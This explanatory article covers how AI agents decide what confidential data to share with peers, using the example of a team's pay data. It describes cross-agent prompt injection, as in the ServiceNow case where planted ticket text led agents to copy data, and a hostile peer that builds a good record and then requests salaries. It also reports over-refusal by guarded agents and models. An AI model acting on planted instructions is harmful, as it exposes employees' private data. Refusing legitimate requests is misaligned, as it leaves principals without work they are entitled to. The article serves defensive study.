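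Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). Yang and colleagues suggest testing this kind of claim by removing the connection between the agents and seeing whether the attack still works. By that test, the flaws fixed in October would mostly count as ordinary ones, because a single agent and a single careless server are enough to exploit them. Unrelated teams made the same programming mistake, but that is weak evidence about trust between agents. The ServiceNow attack did depend on the connection, since the agent that read the ticket had to recruit another to copy the data. Vervier is therefore right about how such attacks begin, but planted text can reach further through a trusted agent than it otherwise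 would.

Recording where messages and their content come from appears to help. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested 14 types of attack on a system of six agents. Signing messages and tracking the origin of their content reduced successful injection between agents by 91%. This is one author's result on one system, and the figure covers both measures together. Signatures alone would have done little against the ServiceNow attack, because genuine agents carried out every step.

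### Past conduct

A peer with a long record of good behaviour may seem safer than a stranger. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use such a record. They showed a model five earlier rounds of questions with two peers' answers, where one peer was always right and the other always wrong. The model then had to answer a new question after seeing both peers' answers and reasoning.

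After training models on this task, the researchers swapped the peers' roles, so the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. In another test, both peers were wrong.

| Model and subject | Accuracy, normal | Roles swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, mathematics | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, mathematics | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
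| Qwen 2.5-3B, programming | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, programming | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Swapping the roles made little difference, so the models had mostly ignored the record and judged the answers they were given. They still depended heavily on their peers, and their accuracy fell sharply when both peers were wrong. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 37 and 74 questions, so the small differences may be chance, but the sharp drop is far too large to be.

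Epistemic Context Learning, the researchers' remedy, separates the two judgements. The model first writes a profile of each peer from the history alone. It then receives the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the history. This raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy in mathematics from 56.7% to 67.6% without extra training. The researchers then trained models with an added reward for naming the reliable peer. With the full method, a model with 4 billion parameters outperformed one about eight times its size that had no access to the history.

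These results show that a model can learn which peers give correct answers, but not that it can learn which peers keep data confidential. A project-manager agent whose arithmetic is always correct could still paste the pay table into a status report. A more useful record would show what each peer had asked for and whether data sent to it had later turned up in the wrong place. The personnel agent can record the requests itself, but it will rarely find out where the data went.

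Trust based on past conduct also creates a new weakness. The better a model becomes at relying on a peer's record, the more harm that peer can do by changing its behaviour, which the swap test simulates. A hostile peer could spend months asking only for meeting times and cost totals, then request the pay table once the personnel agent trusts it. If hostile and honest peers behave identically until that point, the personnel agent can't use their records to tell them apart. A compromised peer doesn't need to build trust first, because it already has the good record it earned before the supplier's offer arrived.

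Good conduct in small matters shouldn't be enough for an agent to trust a peer in much larger ones. A year of proper requests for totals is decent evidence that the next request for a total is proper, but weak evidence that a request for names and salaries is.

### False identities

When agents share their opinions of each other, an attacker can fake some of those opinions. Suppose five honest agents each rate a peer 2 out of 5. If the peer's owner creates 45 more agents that each rate it 5, the average rises to 4.7. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The owner can also retire an agent with a bad reputation and bring it back under a new name.

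Inside one company, administrators can prevent most of this by registering every agent and linking it to an owner. Open networks are harder to protect. Yang and colleagues note that some defences are said to work as long as the share of malicious agents stays below a certain limit, but that assurance means little if agents can join freely or create new agents while the system runs. They also warn that agents sharing a model or a source of information may agree without having independent evidence. Agreement among 24 agents on a forum, as in AE Studio's experiment, may therefore reflect the view of a single owner.

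Developers are trying to build reputations that agents can carry between networks. In a survey of agents that buy and sell, also titled *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain. One provides portable reputation records. The other has an "evaluator" decide whether an agent delivered what it promised, and links the outcome to those records. Ratings tied to completed jobs are more expensive to fake than free ones, although an owner can still fake them by trading with itself. The evaluator also becomes a target, because anyone who compromises it can give bad agents good reputations. Even with a record of on-time deliveries, the personnel agent would not know whether a buyer protects confidential data.

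### What the request reveals

The only evidence the personnel agent always has is the request. Budget planning requires only a total, so a request for names is a warning sign. The sign is weaker if honest peers often make the same request.

Suppose 1% of peers are compromised, and that compromised peers ask for unneeded names half the time while honest peers do so 5% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative. Out of 10,000 peers, 100 are compromised and 50 of those ask for names. Of the 9,900 honest peers, 495 ask too. The probability that a peer asking for names is compromised is therefore

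50 / (50 + 495) ≈ 9.2%.

The request has made compromise about nine times as likely, but roughly ten out of eleven peers that send it are still honest.

The result depends heavily on how common compromised peers are. If one peer in a thousand is compromised, the probability rises to only 1%, but if one in ten is, it rises to 53%. The signal is also weaker when honest agents request data carelessly. If they asked for unneeded names a quarter of the time, the 9.2% would fall to about 2%. A company that teaches its own agents to request only what they need therefore makes compromised agents easier to spot.

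A second request for names would raise the probability from 9.2% to about 50% only if the two requests were independent, and often they aren't. An honest agent with a badly written template will ask for names every time, so repeated requests may come from a bad template rather than an attacker.

An explanation inside a request is weak evidence that the request is legitimate, because an attacker can easily add "for the audit". The phrase becomes useful evidence only if the personnel agent can confirm the audit with someone else, such as the finance department. AppOmni recommends comparing an agent's original task with the tools it later used, since a departure from a harmless task is a strong sign of manipulation. A monitor that sees the whole workflow can make this comparison, but the personnel agent usually can't because it sees only the final message.

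An attacker that knows about these checks can evade them by asking only for what an honest peer would ask for, but then it gets only the total.

### The cost of false suspicion

If the personnel agent treated all 545 requests for names as attacks, it would stop 50 compromised peers and obstruct 495 honest ones. A person who spent ten minutes reviewing each request would need about 91 hours, only about 8 of them spent on real attacks. Costello told AdExchanger that human review was the only real fix for the ServiceNow problem, but acknowledged that it would undercut the automation customers were paying for.

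Automatic filters can be just as harmful. Help Net Security describes a test of PromptGuard, a tool that discards any email or document it flags, including any useful data inside. Under one attack, an agent protected by PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. Agents can also learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

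PIPETTE, the same researchers' defence, trains an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. In tests without attacks, the retrained agent completed 64.95% of its tasks, compared with 61.86% before retraining, so the extra caution did not make it less useful. PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in the test where it completed so few tasks, which suggests that a small gain in security can come with a large drop in completed tasks.

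Attackers can also exploit suspicion. Someone who wants to delay a rival's bid could plant text that makes the rival's agent send strange requests, or fill a shared rating system with complaints about that agent. If the personnel agent cuts off every peer that looks compromised, the attacker can stop honest work without stealing any data. The harm is smaller if the personnel agent responds to a warning sign by sending less data instead of breaking off contact. An honest project-manager agent that asked for names but received only the figure 123,000 can still finish its budget.

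## When should an agent refuse, and when should it share less?

When the personnel agent has doubts about a peer, it can share part of the pay table rather than all or none of it. In *Reasoning about the Impacts of Information Sharing*, Bisdikian, Cerutti and colleagues (2013) measure how much an agent shares with a "degree of disclosure" from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the full message). In their example, British intelligence knows that Germany will invade France, but tells its two spies in France only that a European country will invade.

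A single number doesn't show how differently partial answers work. Suppose Eva leads the team, Ana and Chloe are engineers, and Ben and Dev are analysts.

| Kind of answer | What the project-manager agent receives |
|---|---|
| Breakdown by role | Quarterly cost of 36,000 for the lead, 49,500 for engineers and 37,500 for analysts |
| Aggregate | 123,000 |
| Coarser value | "Between 120,000 and 130,000" |
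| Yes or no | "Yes, the team costs less than 130,000" |
| Release after verification | The total, once the finance department confirms the request |
| Referral to the principal | Whatever the payroll manager approves |

The breakdown looks harmless, but Eva is the only team lead, so dividing 36,000 by three gives her monthly pay.

Text can be reduced in other ways. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that summarises a financial report for two people. The agent gives a senior manager specific figures and client information, but gives a junior analyst an overview that masks the clients' names and reduces the company's strategy to "exploring new markets". The example is hypothetical, and the paper proposes the design without testing it.

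Release after verification works best when the requester supplies the detail and the system only checks it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents in a simulated shop where two customers matched the same search. When the search returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and leaked its data. Showing the agents every match made both errors rarer, but even a masked list revealed the other customer's street. A search that asked for the user's street and checked it on the server ruled out both errors, provided the user told the truth. But this search would also work for anyone else who knew the street. A project code has the same weakness, so the personnel agent would still need to verify who is asking.

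A partial answer can also reveal more than silence would. In *AgentSocialBench*, Wang and Jiang (2026) gave agents rules for protecting private facts, including ready-made vague phrases. Full disclosures fell sharply, but hints increased. The overall leak rate fell from 0.36 to 0.32 between two parties and rose from 0.11 to 0.13 in larger groups. An agent that would have said nothing about a user's diet now mentioned "health considerations" because it had an approved phrase for it. They call this the "abstraction paradox". Part of the increase in hints may come from the scoring, since the paper lists a phrase very similar to "health considerations" as acceptable. Still, if a task doesn't need a subject, leaving it out is safer than describing it vaguely. When friends plan a hike with someone who has cancer, her agent can say that she prefers short, shaded trails without mentioning her health.

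Agents also leak data by adding unnecessary details to legitimate messages. In the failures that *Loyal Agents* (2026) analyses, the agent supported a legitimate request with a fact the other party hadn't asked for. In one case, another run of the same model in the same scenario produced no measured leak, which suggests the task didn't require the extra fact. The personnel agent would make a similar mistake if it sent the total and added that costs were up because of Eva's raise.

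### Weighing benefit against harm

To choose between two answers, the personnel agent can compare what the fuller one adds. It should prefer the fuller answer only if

extra benefit > probability of misuse × extra harm.

The right-hand side is the usual definition of risk. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), a study by IBM and the US Department of Defense, uses it to decide who may see sensitive information.

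Suppose the total brings 100 units of benefit, because the budget needs it, and would do 50 units of harm if misused. The breakdown adds only 10 units of benefit, because it makes planning slightly more precise, but would add 200 units of harm if misused, because it exposes Eva's pay. The personnel agent should add the breakdown only if the probability of misuse is below 10/200, or 5%.

| Suspicion | Value of sending the total | Value added by the breakdown | Best reply |
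|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 − 0.5 = 99.5 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Total and breakdown |
| 9.2% | 100 − 4.6 = 95.4 | 10 − 18.4 = −8.4 | Total only |
| 100% | 100 − 50 = 50 | 10 − 200 = −190 | Total only |

The 9.2% is the suspicion calculated earlier for a peer that asks for names it doesn't need. The total is worth sending at any level of suspicion, so here the personnel agent always answers and uses its suspicion only to decide what to share.

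This result assumes that the company gets its budget even if the peer is compromised. That is reasonable for the company's own project-manager agent, whose owner still needs the budget, but not for an impostor. If misuse also eliminates the benefit, the total is worth sending only when 100 × (1 − p) exceeds 50 × p, where p is the probability of misuse. This means p must be below two-thirds. A known competitor's agent should get nothing because its probability of misuse is above that threshold.

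Honest peers can also misuse data through carelessness, so the probability of misuse is higher than the probability of compromise. If 5% of honest peers would paste the breakdown into a shared report, a peer with a 1% chance of being compromised has about a 6% chance of misusing it, which is enough to rule out sharing the breakdown.

The British spies illustrate how much depends on what a recipient would do with the information. James is clever and loyal, while Alec is less clever and may be disloyal. The agency thinks James has a 90% chance of working out that the invader is Germany, compared with 40% for Alec. Yet the rule allows the agency to tell James and not Alec. James has a 10% chance of causing the worst outcome, which would cost 100,000, and Alec has a 48% chance. Otherwise, the cost is 10,000. The expected harm is therefore 19,000 for James and 53,200 for Alec, against a benefit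 of 25,000. (The paper prints 10,000 for James, but its own formula gives 19,000, and the verdict is the same.)

### Disclosures that are forbidden whatever the benefit

Many confidentiality rules do not allow for weighing the benefits of sharing against the risks. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a paper about sharing information in the US military, describes the traditional need-to-know rule, under which a recipient must hold a clearance that matches the document's classification and must need the information. A recipient who does not meet both conditions is refused, however useful the document might be.

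Promises, third parties' rights and contextual norms can work in the same way. They often lead to the same decision as the expected-value rule, but not always.

| Situation | Weighing, if the company counts only its own gains and losses | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A highly trusted peer would find names convenient but doesn't need them | Share | Need to know: withhold |
| A peer at 1% suspicion wants the breakdown, but payroll promised Eva to keep her pay private | Share | Promise: withhold unless Eva agrees |
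| A trusted insurer's agent offers a discount for an employee's medical history | Share | Third party's rights: withhold unless the employee agrees |
| The tax authority asks for everyone's pay, which only costs the company time | Withhold | Contextual norm: share |

Someone who favours weighing can reply that the calculation left out the harm of breaking the promise to Eva, which occurs as soon as the personnel agent sends the breakdown, even if nobody misuses it. If that harm is 20 units, sharing the breakdown at 1% suspicion is worth 10 − 2 − 20 = −12, and the agent should withhold it under both approaches. But if the breakdown were worth 50 units to the project, weighing would again favour sharing it. The promise would then protect Eva only until somebody had a valuable enough use for her pay details, which is less protection than payroll promised her.

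The disagreement over third parties is partly about whose losses count. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, notes in its work on information sharing that the risks fall on several groups of people, and that decisions about those risks are also spread across the groups. A company that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm to Eva. For this reason, Li and Shi (2026) test the confidentiality of third parties separately in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*. An agent that names the witnesses to an incident fails this test, even if it reveals nothing about the person it represents.

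One practical advantage of fixed rules is that a peer can't argue its way past them. When an agent weighs benefit against risk, a peer can exaggerate the benefit. If the personnel agent believes the project-manager agent's claim that the breakdown is worth 1,000 units, it will share the breakdown even at 100% suspicion. The data's owner should therefore set the benefit values in advance.

Rigid rules also fail in practice. Cheng and colleagues argue that organisations respond to them with improvised exceptions or almost unlimited access, and that nobody then keeps track of the risk. Their system denies any request whose risk is above a "hard boundary", allows any request below a "soft boundary", and allows those in between with safeguards such as extra auditing.

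However, the hard boundary is still only a level of risk, so it can't represent Payroll's promise to Eva, which holds even if the peer is completely trustworthy. It is safer to rule out the forbidden answers first and then weigh only those that remain. Here, the promise rules out the breakdown but allows the total.

### Hard cases for weighing

The formula treats a disclosure as one bet among many, but the personnel agent can't take a disclosure back. Bisdikian and colleagues assume that the sender loses all control of information once it is shared. The abstract of *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that malicious users may do damage before anyone takes mitigating steps. Extra auditing may identify who leaked Eva's pay, but her colleagues will still know it. A leaked password is easier to remedy because the company can replace it. Since the personnel agent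 can send more later, it should often send the total now and hold back the breakdown until someone has checked the request.

The probability of misuse is also hard to know. Cheng and colleagues admit that their probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access policy is a guess about future behaviour. They first rank requests by how likely misuse seems, then assign probabilities that rise with the ranking and adjust them with experience. A ranking alone can't show whether a request is above or below the 5% threshold for sharing the breakdown. In the earlier calculation, the same request for names implied a suspicion of anywhere from 1% to 53%, depending on how common compromised peers were. Sharing the breakdown is justified at 1% but not at 53%, while sharing the total is justified at both, so the total is the better choice when nobody knows the true figure. The harm is uncertain too,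 and if exposing Eva's pay could do 2,000 units of harm, the threshold for the breakdown would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

Peers that are copies of each other create a different problem, because one planted text might compromise all of them at once. Suppose a company has 100 teams, each with its own copy of the project-manager agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of being compromised. If the copies fail independently, the company can expect about one misused breakdown, with a harm of 200 against a total benefit of 1,000. If they all fail together, the company faces a 1% chance of losing 20,000 and a 99% chance of losing nothing. The expected harm is 200 in both cases, so the rule gives the same answer.

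That answer is wrong if leaking everyone's pay is worse than 100 separate leaks. If the harm would be 150,000 because staff would leave or sue, the expected harm is 1,500 and the personnel agent should withhold the breakdown from every copy. Cheng and colleagues propose giving each user a limited "line of risk credit" to cap the total risk. This limits the expected harm but not the loss if all the copies fail together. Copies also review each other's requests poorly, because text that fooled one may fool another.

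In an emergency, withholding can do more harm than sharing. *RAdAC* gives the example of troops under heavy fire who need a piece of information even if the enemy might obtain it. In *TRAAC*, Burnett, Chen and colleagues say that refusing every request the rules didn't foresee may hamper critical decisions in healthcare. Weighing benefit against risk can handle such cases if the benefit includes the harm that sharing would prevent. Suppose the fire service's agent asks which of the five team members are in a burning building. If the answer is worth 10,000 units and misuse would do 200 units of harm, the personnel agent should answer however suspicious it is of the request. A need-to-know rule written without fires in mind would block the answer.

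But attackers can invent emergencies. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* proposes that a policy specify in advance when need may override risk. The policy can also require another person or an automated service to confirm the need, and the system records each decision with its reasons. The personnel agent could check the building's fire alarm before replying, which is quick and doesn't rely on the requester's word.

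### Who should decide?

The model that runs the personnel agent can interpret the request best, but its judgement may be poor. Li and Shi tested 13 models that had to represent one party while talking to another. A model failed if it leaked information, gave in to pressure or refused a legitimate request. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases. Three others failed in 54% to 75%, mostly because they refused things their own principal had asked for. Models from the same developer could differ widely, with Qwen3-32B failing in 16.5% of cases and the newer Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%. A company that lets the model decide what to disclose could therefore change its disclosure policy just by upgrading the model.

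Li and colleagues propose having a separate component decide whether to refuse or share less, because planted text can manipulate the main model. This component would combine a language model with formal rules and take no part in the task. It would still need to read the context of each request, so planted text could reach it too.

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built and tested a guard model that reviews each action an agent proposes and chooses to execute it, ask a person or refuse. The guard gives each choice a probability and refuses if refusal is the most likely. Otherwise, it compares only the other two probabilities and executes the action if execution's share of their total exceeds a threshold set by the company. If the probabilities are 50% for executing, 30% for asking and 20% for refusing, that share is 50/(50 + 30) = 62.5%, so the guard would execute the action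 with a threshold of 50% and ask with a threshold of 80%. A company can therefore make the guard more or less cautious without changing when it refuses. But refusal still depends on the model recognising a forbidden action, so a promise to Eva needs a rule that doesn't depend on a probability.

Fixed rules for sharing data are predictable but go out of date. *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane* (2026), which is about agents that manage computer networks for different operators, says the operators can agree in advance on exactly what data to exchange. It warns that such agreements can be limiting and "ossify quickly", but leaves open how independently run agents should decide what to share.

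The principal can settle cases that the rules don't cover, but each question takes up a person's time. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should ask its user a question only when the expected gain exceeds the burden on the user. The proposal was developed for unclear instructions, but it also fits confidential data. Suppose the payroll manager can always tell whether a request is honest. If the chance of a dishonest request is 1%, the personnel agent would share the breakdown without asking, and asking adds only 1.9 units by catching the rare bad request. At 5% asking adds 9.5 units, and at 9.2% it adds about 9.1. If the burden of an interruption is 5 units, the agent should ask at 5% and 9.2% but decide for itself at 1%.

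Chen and colleagues warn that routine interruptions train people to approve even the most consequential alerts without scrutiny. But in their tests, small open-weight models often asked too little, going ahead in more than 56% of the cases where they should have asked. Even the best general-purpose models chose correctly among the three options only about 70% to 73% of the time.

The agent also needs to ask the right principal. The payroll manager can approve a new use of the team's total, but only Eva can release payroll from its promise to her. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can settle any dispute. When several organisations share a system, they depend on agreed rules. On the open internet, no common authority exists.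 There, the personnel agent can consult its own principal but can't rely on anyone to restrain the peer after the data has left, which is a reason to share less.

For the wage request, the company could use a fixed rule that forbids sharing individual pay and pre-approves sharing the total for project budgets. The model would match each request to an approved answer, and requests that match none would go to the payroll manager. The model's mistakes would then matter less, because it could choose the wrong approved answer but could not approve a new one.

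### How should an agent refuse?

A refusal can give information away. Li and Shi recommend that agents "decline without enumerating". "I can't discuss that" reveals less than "I can't share their medical history", from which the peer learns that there is a history to ask about. Even "I can neither confirm nor deny" a particular fact reveals what kind of fact the agent is protecting.

The recommendation is one of seven rules that Li and Shi wrote after studying more than 50 failures by Claude Sonnet. They tested the rules together, so their results don't show how much this one helps. The full set made no clear difference to the nine better models and worsened the performance of the three that refused too much. One likely reason is that agents following the rules must treat the other party as an "adversarial stranger". With these instructions, agents sometimes mistook their own principal for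 that stranger, and they refused in 9 of 12 test cases. Labelling each message with who would read it reduced the refusals to 3. The personnel agent should likewise know whether it is replying to the payroll manager or to another company's agent before it decides how guarded to be.

If the project-manager agent is honest, a vague refusal may lead it to repeat the request, try another agent or guess at the missing figure. A better reply would be "The team's wage cost for the quarter is 123,000. I can't provide more detail. For other requests, contact the payroll office." This gives the agent what it needs and a way to appeal, without mentioning Eva or any suspicion.

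The personnel agent should also say when it has reduced an answer. If it rounds a figure to 125,000 without saying so, the project-manager agent may treat it as exact and get the budget wrong by 2,000. Inventing a figure to avoid refusing would be worse. The personnel agent should record its reason for a refusal, such as the promise to Eva or a 9.2% suspicion, in a log that the payroll manager can read but the project-manager agent can't.

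## How is an information-flow policy written?

The rule proposed for the wage request forbids sharing individual pay and pre-approves sharing the team's total for project budgets. A payroll manager could follow that rule, but a program that checks messages needs more detail, such as which data count as pay, what happens when an agent mixes them with other data, and who may receive the mixture. Computer scientists have been developing notations for such rules since the 1970s, and most rule languages for AI agents build on those notations.

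### Labels and permitted flows

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) starts from a set of labels, a relation between them and a way of combining them. The relation A → B means information labelled A may move to a place labelled B. The combination A ⊕ B is the label of anything computed from one input labelled A and another labelled B.

Suppose the company labels its data public, internal or confidential, in rising order of secrecy. Information may move up but not down, so public → internal holds and confidential → internal doesn't. The project plan is internal and the pay table is confidential. If an agent uses both to work out the labour cost of each project phase, the result is confidential, because internal ⊕ confidential = confidential.

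When a calculation combines data from several sources, the result's label must be at least as restrictive as every source's label, or the result could leak a secret. It should be no more restrictive than that requires. The label that meets both conditions is the least upper bound of the sources' labels, meaning the least restrictive label to which all of them may flow.

Denning's labels form a lattice, a finite set in which any two labels have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, the highest label that may flow to both. Every label may flow to itself, and if A → B and B → C, then A → C. She argues that these properties follow from what a flow is. For example, if a policy let a program store a + b in some file but not a alone, the program could set b to zero and store a anyway.

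A value computed from the inputs a₁, …, aₙ may go to a destination b only if

label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b).

*Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) points out that this single check is equivalent to checking every source separately. An agent that builds a message from 50 records therefore has to track only one label.

Information can also flow when a program copies no data. Suppose the personnel agent sends the project-manager agent a meeting invitation only if Eva earns more than 10,000. The invitation contains no pay data, but anyone who knows the condition learns something about her pay from whether the invitation arrives. Denning calls this an implicit flow. To control it, the system has to treat the condition as another source and check that the policy allows Eva's pay to flow to the project-manager agent, whether or not the condition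 is true.

Denning and Denning also show that no procedure can decide in every case whether a program leaks, because it would have to solve the halting problem. Any checker that catches every leak will therefore reject some harmless programs. Theirs rejects any program whose text contains a forbidden flow, even one that can never happen, as in "if x = 0, then if x ≠ 0, copy the secret".

### Rules for reading and writing

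David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known confidentiality rules at MITRE in 1973, according to lecture slides from Williams College (2023). Each agent has its own label, called a clearance. It may read only data at or below its clearance and write only to places at or above it. In Denning's notation, an agent with clearance L may read a only if label(a) → L, and write to b only if L → label(b). Data can therefore pass through the agent from a to b only if label(a) → label(b).

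These rules work without anyone knowing what happens inside the agent, which suits language models. But they also block a lot of harmless messages. If the personnel agent has confidential clearance and the project-manager agent has internal clearance, the first can't send the second anything, not even the date of a public holiday.

Biba's rules for integrity reverse the direction. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, summarise them as keeping low-integrity data from influencing actions that require higher-integrity inputs. An agent may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and write only to places no more trustworthy than itself. With two labels, data may flow from trusted to untrusted (trusted → untrusted) but not back, and combining the two produces untrusted data (trusted ⊕ untrusted = untrusted).

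Under these rules, a trusted payment agent could never read a supplier's invoice. This would protect the agent from instructions planted in the invoice, but it would also prevent the agent from finding out how much to pay. Girrens and Wang had this problem with their system, which checks confidentiality and integrity before an agent acts. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for prompt injection, switching on the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many ordinary tasks require acting on outside data.

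When each value has both a secrecy label and a trust label, the system combines the secrecy labels separately from the trust labels. If the project-manager agent puts the team's wage cost (confidential, trusted) in the same document as a supplier's offer (public, untrusted), the document is confidential and untrusted. The agent may not publish it, and nothing in it may trigger a payment.

### Agents with different owners

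A single ranking of secrecy levels can't keep two owners' data secret from each other. One of any two labels is always at or below the other, so information can flow in at least one direction. Suppose a contractor joins the project. The company wants to hide its wages from the contractor, and the contractor wants to hide its profit margin from the company. They need labels A and B for which neither A → B nor B → A holds, which a single ranking can't provide.

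Denning's second type of lattice can keep two owners' data separate. Each label is a set of categories, and data may move only to a place whose label includes all of the data's categories. In her example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a mixture of medical and financial data may go only where both categories are allowed. With the categories "payroll" and "contractor", neither owner's data can flow to a place marked only for the other's. Someone still has to assign the categories and decide when mixed data may leave, and two companies may have no administrator they both trust.

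Myers and Liskov solve this by having each owner write its own part of the label. The part names the owner and the readers it permits, as in {Payroll: personnel, manager}. When a program combines data, the result keeps every owner's part, and only readers whom all the owners permit may receive it. The exact rules are:

- owners(L₁ ⊕ L₂) = owners(L₁) ∪ owners(L₂)
- readers(L₁ ⊕ L₂, o) = readers(L₁, o) ∩ readers(L₂, o) for each owner o, where a label that doesn't mention o counts as permitting everyone
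- L₁ → L₂ holds if L₂ keeps every owner in L₁ and adds no readers to any of their lists.

Suppose the project-manager agent adds the team's quarterly wage cost to the contractor's quote of 40,000. The three agents are "personnel", "manager" and "contractor", and the two owners are Payroll and Contractor.

| Data | Label |
|---|---|
| Wage cost: 123,000 | {Payroll: personnel, manager} |
| Quote: 40,000 | {Contractor: personnel, manager, contractor} |
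| Labour cost: 163,000 | {Payroll: personnel, manager; Contractor: personnel, manager, contractor} |

The permitted readers of the labour cost are

{personnel, manager} ∩ {personnel, manager, contractor} = {personnel, manager}.

The project-manager agent may therefore send the figure of 163,000 to the personnel agent. It may not send it to the contractor's agent, because Payroll doesn't list that agent. The contractor could subtract its own quote of 40,000 from the total to find the team's wage cost.

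Keeping the two lists separate shows whose permission is missing. Payroll can't change the contractor's list, but if it adds the contractor's agent to its own list for the wage cost, a newly computed labour cost may go to all three agents without any action by the contractor. With a single merged list, nobody could tell whether Payroll's approval was enough.

The set of permitted readers can shrink quickly when data from different owners is combined. In Myers and Liskov's example of a medical study, researchers analyse patient data with another company's statistics package, and that company wants to protect its database. The result carries both owners' restrictions, so at first only the package's owner may read it. The researchers can't see the result until that company relaxes its part of the label.

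Myers and Liskov assume that authentication is reliable and that the programs run on a trusted platform. That is plausible within one company, but once the personnel agent sends data to the contractor's server, Payroll's label has an effect only if the software there enforces it.

### Noninterference

A system can check labels and still leak data, for example by ignoring implicit flows. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines the security goal independently of the mechanism used to enforce it. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

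Let w be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it, and let p_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands of group G. Let out(u, w) be what user u sees after the sequence w. Group G does not interfere with group H if

out(u, w) = out(u, p_G(w))

for every sequence w and every user u in H.

Suppose a payroll clerk raises Ben's monthly pay from 6,000 to 6,500, and the project-manager agent then asks how many people are on the team. The answer is five with or without the clerk's command, so this exchange satisfies noninterference. If the agent asks for the quarterly wage cost instead, the answer is 124,500 with the command and 123,000 without it, so the correct reply violates noninterference. A policy that allows declassification can therefore require noninterference only for the information it doesn't declassify.

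Unlike Denning, Goguen and Meseguer don't require permissions to chain together. Their policies can let the pay table influence a totalling program, and let that program influence the project-manager agent, without letting the pay table reach the agent directly. They exclude secrets that someone infers from permitted data, so their definition can't be used to judge whether a permitted total gives away too much.

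### The LLMbda calculus

Language models complicate noninterference because the same prompt can produce different replies and because some agents write and run code. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) introduces LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label, and proves a version of noninterference that covers both cases.

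The conversation with the model also has a label, which is the least upper bound of the labels on everything the program has sent to the model. The model's reply inherits this label, and so does anything computed by code in the reply. If the personnel agent puts the pay table into its conversation, every later reply in that conversation is labelled secret, even if it reveals nothing about pay.

To avoid this, a program can "fork" the conversation. It asks about the pay table in a temporary copy and then discards the copy. The answer is still secret, but the main conversation stays public unless the program puts the answer into it. A program can also clear a conversation and start again.

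The main theorem compares two runs that differ only in data an observer isn't allowed to see. For example, Eva might earn 12,000 in one run and 9,000 in the other. If both runs always finish, every result the observer can see has exactly the same probability in each, so changing Eva's pay doesn't make any public message more or less likely.

Some runs don't finish, though, because they go on forever or a label check stops them. Let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities of a visible result x in the two runs. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance of not finishing. The theorem says that there is a third set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, for which

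μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x)

for every x. It follows that the distance between μ and ν (half the sum of their differences over all results) is at most the average of the two chances of not finishing. If the runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, the distance is at most 3%.

To construct ω, Garby and colleagues imagine a version of the program that skips each calculation as soon as its label becomes secret and uses an empty value instead. This version behaves the same whatever Eva earns, and it produces every visible result at least as often as the original. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

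The theorem applies to every program written in LLMbda, including agents that generate code. FIDES, an earlier system, had a similar guarantee for only one fixed agent design, and CaMeL, which also lets a model write code, had none. Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL that show why a proof is useful. One was an implicit flow of the kind Denning had described in 1976. CaMeL updated a variable's label only if the program changed the variable, so a variable left unchanged could reveal a secret.

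LLMbda stops a program if a secret condition led it to try to write to a public conversation. The stop can reveal one yes-or-no fact, such as whether Eva earns more than 10,000. CaMeL had the same weakness. It also restarted failed programs in a loop that its label tracking didn't cover, so an attacker could repeat the leak and extract a whole secret piece by piece.

In a second theorem, Garby and colleagues prove that deliberately changing data's integrity label from untrusted to trusted can't cause secrets to leak. An agent might make such a change after sorting an outsider's email into one of a few fixed categories.

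Both theorems take the labels as given. LLMbda treats a value without a label as public and trusted, so if nobody labels the pay table, an agent could send it to anyone and both theorems would still hold. The proofs also assume that a model's reply depends only on the current conversation. If a provider's model retained data from earlier conversations, Eva's pay could pass into a later one without a label.

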